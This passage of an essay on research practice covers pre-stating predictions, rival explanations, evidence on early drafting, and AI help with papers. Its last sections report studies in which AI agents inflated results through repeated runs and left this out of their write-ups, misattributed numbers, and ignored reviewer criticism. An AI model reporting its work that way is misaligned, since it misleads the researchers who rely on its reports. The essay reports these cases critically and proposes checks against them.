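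Before each key experiment, the researcher should add a rough number to the expected result in the draft's placeholder. "Sycophancy will fall by 5 to 10 percentage points" is more useful than "sycophancy will fall". Adding the number takes perhaps ten minutes, which is too long for exploratory experiments that run in seconds. The researcher can also start to treat the predicted number as a target. To avoid that, they can choose the bug checks in advance and run the same ones whether or not the result matches the prediction.

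It helps for researchers to tell their mentor in advance which result would make them give up the claim, because a standard they keep to themselves is easy to change later. However, a bug or a poor test may then lead them to give up a true claim. The philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientific claims must be falsifiable, accepted that some stubbornness is useful, because people who drop a theory too soon never learn what it could explain. A reasonable compromise is to agree beforehand to allow one rerun and then accept the result.

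Putting a rival account in the draft takes more work. In the sycophancy project, the training may simply have made the model more argumentative. Under both accounts, the model should agree less often with users who are wrong. But if it has become argumentative, it should also agree less often with users who are right, so the researcher needs to test those cases too. Writing the rival account might take half a day, and the extra experiment might take several more days. Authors tend to invent weak rivals, so it helps to ask a colleague for one. This safeguard is the most relevant to the mistake in Nanda's universality work, but it works only if somebody thinks of the right rival. Nanda accepts that researchers sometimes have to move on after a reasonable effort, even though they may have missed something.

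A hostile reader may think of a rival explanation that the team missed. The reader should be somewho gains nothing if the paper succeeds, which usually rules out the mentor, who is often a co-author. The review takes a colleague a few hours and is somewhat uncomfortable for the researcher. In a 12-week project, week eight is a good time for it, because the claims are fairly settled and the researcher can still run an experiment that the reader asks for. The reader should get the research log along with the draft, because results that don't fit the paper's claims may appear only in the log.

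## Does writing early help, and does it still help when AI writes the draft?

These safeguards take time, and they are only worth it if early drafting helps. Its advocates tend not to separate three claims: that writing improves the writer's understanding, that writing early leads to better experiments, and that papers drafted early turn out better. One can be true without the others. Writing might clarify a researcher's thinking just as well in week nine as in week two, and an early draft might improve the experiments but still commit the author to an uninteresting claim.

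### Does writing improve understanding?

The best evidence that writing early helps comes from schools. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments in which pupils in grades 1 to 12 wrote about what they were studying. On average, writing improved learning by 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) lists nearly the same effect for science (0.31), social studies (0.31) and mathematics (0.32). Argumentative writing, the kind closest to a research paper, had a larger effect (0.42), but that figure comes from only seven studies and has a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

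Studies of school pupils are weak evidence about researchers. Pupils write about material their teacher already understands, and a test can show whether they have learned it, whereas a researcher writes about something nobody knows yet and may end up with a clear account of a false idea. Graham and colleagues also left out studies whose control group used writing to learn, unless the treatment group spent more time on it. Researchers already write log entries, slides and messages to their mentor, so a draft probably adds less for them than writing adds for a pupil who would otherwise do none.

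The best-known experiments on academics are by the psychologist Robert Boice, who studied whether writing on a schedule makes them more productive. In his 1983 study, 27 academics completed a programme of about ten weeks, with nine people in each of three groups. One group agreed not to write. Another scheduled sessions but had no quota. People in the last group had to send $15 to an organisation they despised whenever they missed their target of three pages. Krashen (2002), in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*, re-analysed the results:

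| Condition | Pages a day | New ideas a day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | 0.1–0.2 | 0.06–0.09 | – |
| Writing when in the mood | 0.3–0.4 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.8 |
| Regular sessions | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Regular sessions with the $15 penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

Krashen concludes that writing stimulates creative thought, and that regular sessions work best without a penalty, because the penalty produced more pages but fewer ideas per page. The data are too weak for much confidence in either conclusion. Participants tallied their own ideas and included only those useful for a writing project. People who had agreed not to write had little reason to look for such ideas.

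In *‘Write every day!’*, Sword (2016) went back to Boice's original articles and found more problems. The 1983 study began with 42 people, and 15 dropped out, ten of them from the group that wasn't writing. All the participants came from campuses around Albany, New York, and described themselves as procrastinators. Sword also says the middle group wrote only when in the mood, whereas Krashen says they switched to daily writing after 15 scheduled days. The "regular sessions" row of the table is correct only if Krashen is right.

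A second study, from 1989, followed three groups of new academics for a year. Those who wrote daily and had two unannounced visits a week from Boice produced more than nine times as many pages as those who carried on as before. They produced more than twice as many as those who wrote daily without visits, so much of the benefit may have come from the visits. Boice had picked the ten people in the visited group from 14 chronic procrastinators. Sword says that nobody has replicated these studies and that neither shows whether the habit lasted once Boice stopped.

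Sword also collected her own data from 1,323 academics and other university writers in 15 countries. Only 12.8% of the 100 successful academics she interviewed wrote every weekday or aspired to, as did 11.5% of the others, most of whom had come to her writing workshops. So academics can succeed without writing daily, although the survey can't show whether writing daily would help them do better. The historian Kevin Kenny, one of her interviewees, spends five to seven years on a book and lays it all out in detail before writing any prose.

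Boice and Sword both studied how regularly people write. A researcher could write every day and still not start the paper until the last month of the project, so neither of them tells us much about when to start it.

### Does starting early improve the experiments or the paper?

Here the advocates argue from their experience as supervisors. Ting warns that researchers who wait until their results are "finished" will find that they lack analyses the paper needs, including controls. Perez and Nanda also report that writing reveals missing experiments. This probably does happen, since people in such different fields have noticed it. But they mostly noticed it late in projects, when the results were in, and a draft in week three might not have revealed the same gaps.

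Selection could also mislead a supervisor. Suppose 20 students start projects and only ten have a clear question. Eight of those ten draft early, but only two of the others do, because it is hard to draft a paper about a vague question. Suppose also that 80% of the clear projects and 30% of the vague ones lead to good papers, regardless of when the students start writing. On average, the supervisor will see seven of the ten early drafters succeed and only four of the ten late drafters, even though starting early made no difference.

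Hindsight can also make early drafting look more useful than it would have been. A student who discovers in week ten that a control is missing may feel sure that a draft in week four would have exposed it, even if only a result from week eight showed that the control was needed. Wasted work is also harder to remember than the benefits. A supervisor is likely to recall the draft that saved a project, and may never hear about the three days a student spent filling in a figure that was later cut from the paper.

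Registered reports are the nearest formal comparison, but they can't settle whether early drafting helps, because their authors are also promised publication. A fellowship could test early drafting more directly by randomly assigning fellows to write a claim list in week two or week eight. Reviewers who don't know which group wrote each paper would rate the papers, and the organisers would count how many experiments went unused.

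One cohort would probably be too small for the trial. Putting 60 fellows in each group would fill MATS's summer 2026 cohort and give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the true effect were 0.30 standard deviations, as in schools, the same chance of detecting it would require about 175 fellows in each group, or roughly three cohorts of that size.

### Handing over the first draft

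The case for early drafting depends on the researcher doing the writing, but AI agents can now run experiments and write complete papers. Blekhman argues that asking an AI for a first draft, or to put ideas into sentences for the first time, means asking it to do the thinking. He has often expected a grant proposal to be easy to write, then found when he started that ideas that were clear in his head made no sense on the page. If a model had written the proposal, it might have smoothed over the problem without him noticing. "Writing is thinking", a 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, takes the same view. Blekhman still accepts AI for polishing text and finding errors. He quotes an open letter to graduate students by Dennis Hazelett, who bans AI for writing in his lab.

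AI drafts can also make a mentor's job harder. *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (2026), a blog post by a scientist with decades of experience, says that finding sloppy logic and missing pieces in polished AI prose takes twice as much work. This is a particular problem for a living draft, which should show its gaps. A bullet point with no evidence under it looks unfinished, but a model can turn it into a paragraph that looks complete.

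The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* gives one good reply to Blekhman, which is that someone who explains their reasoning to a model is still making it explicit, so enough of the thinking may survive without the writing. It also cites a study in *Science* in which researchers who adopted language models began posting a third to a half more papers, with the largest gains among people whose first language isn't English. The number of papers doesn't measure their quality, but researchers can get help with English grammar without losing the kind of thinking Blekhman wants to protect.

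Another reply is that a researcher can learn from disagreeing with a model. According to *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, research questions suggested by a model are rarely usable as they stand, but judging them forces researchers to say why each one misses what they want to know. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda similarly suggests that researchers give a model their research notes, ask for the key points, and then consider what is missing or misleading. For writer's block, he suggests giving it an outline and some relevant papers and asking for a first draft, but he tells researchers not to just copy the result into the paper. He finds that these drafts sometimes contain good ideas, and that frustration with a bad one can get a researcher writing. As models write better, their drafts may cause less of this frustration.

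It makes sense for the researcher to write the claim list, the predictions in the placeholders and the first version of the introduction, because these contain most of the decisions and are short enough that a model would save little time. A model can draft the methods description from the code, and the researcher can check it against what was run. Drafting with a model also removes one objection to writing early, because a researcher loses little by throwing away eight pages that a model wrote in ten minutes.

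### Asking a model to attack the claims

Models have become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI checkers could detect in papers evaluating government policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July a model found 99% in the part of the test with one error per paper. These figures don't count false alarms, so a researcher still has to judge each complaint, but that is much easier than finding the errors without help.

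A model reviewing the draft should also see the research log, as a human reviewer should. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of AI-produced research with hidden methodological failures. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases, but accuracy rose to 81.5% with the records of the work. The same paper cites evidence that changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content can change an AI reviewer's score, so it is safer to ask the model for the most serious flaw and an experiment that would expose it than for a mark out of ten.

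Criticism of a draft helps only if somebody acts on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents could have learned from this that their projects were failing, but they mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction, as a person under deadline pressure can easily do.

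### When agents keep the draft current

An agent that runs the experiments could also update the draft after each one, which would keep the draft from falling behind. A test by the research group Epoch AI shows why this is risky. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models. It then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

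Both write-ups made the work sound more successful than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also described their methods at length while barely acknowledging the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading them.

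If a method does nothing and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will still be about 3 points above the average. An agent that fills the placeholder in a living draft with its best score would therefore report an improvement that the method didn't produce, even though the score came from a real run. Epoch tested only a few models on one task, where the goal was to beat a score, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects. It does show that a researcher can't rely on an agent to disclose in its write-up how many runs it tried.

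AI agents can also mix up numbers when they write the draft. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems, and an AI judge checked whether the papers matched the agents' work. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed, including 11 of the 15 by GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

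Searching the files for a number therefore catches few misattributions. In their data, that test accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. They built a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, but it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the claims it didn't certify were traceable too. A language model given the same task recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

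In a small project, it is easier to keep each result attached to its source from the start. The agent can write a short report on each experiment for the research log, giving the result first, then the settings, then any interpretation. Every number in the draft should carry the identifier of the run that produced it, and a script should fill the tables from all the planned runs, including the bad ones. The agent can propose changes to the claim list, but the researcher should make them. Checking every exploratory result closely would take too long, so the researcher can wait until a claim depends on one. It is then worth asking the agent for one short script that reproduces the result, reading the script, and running it.
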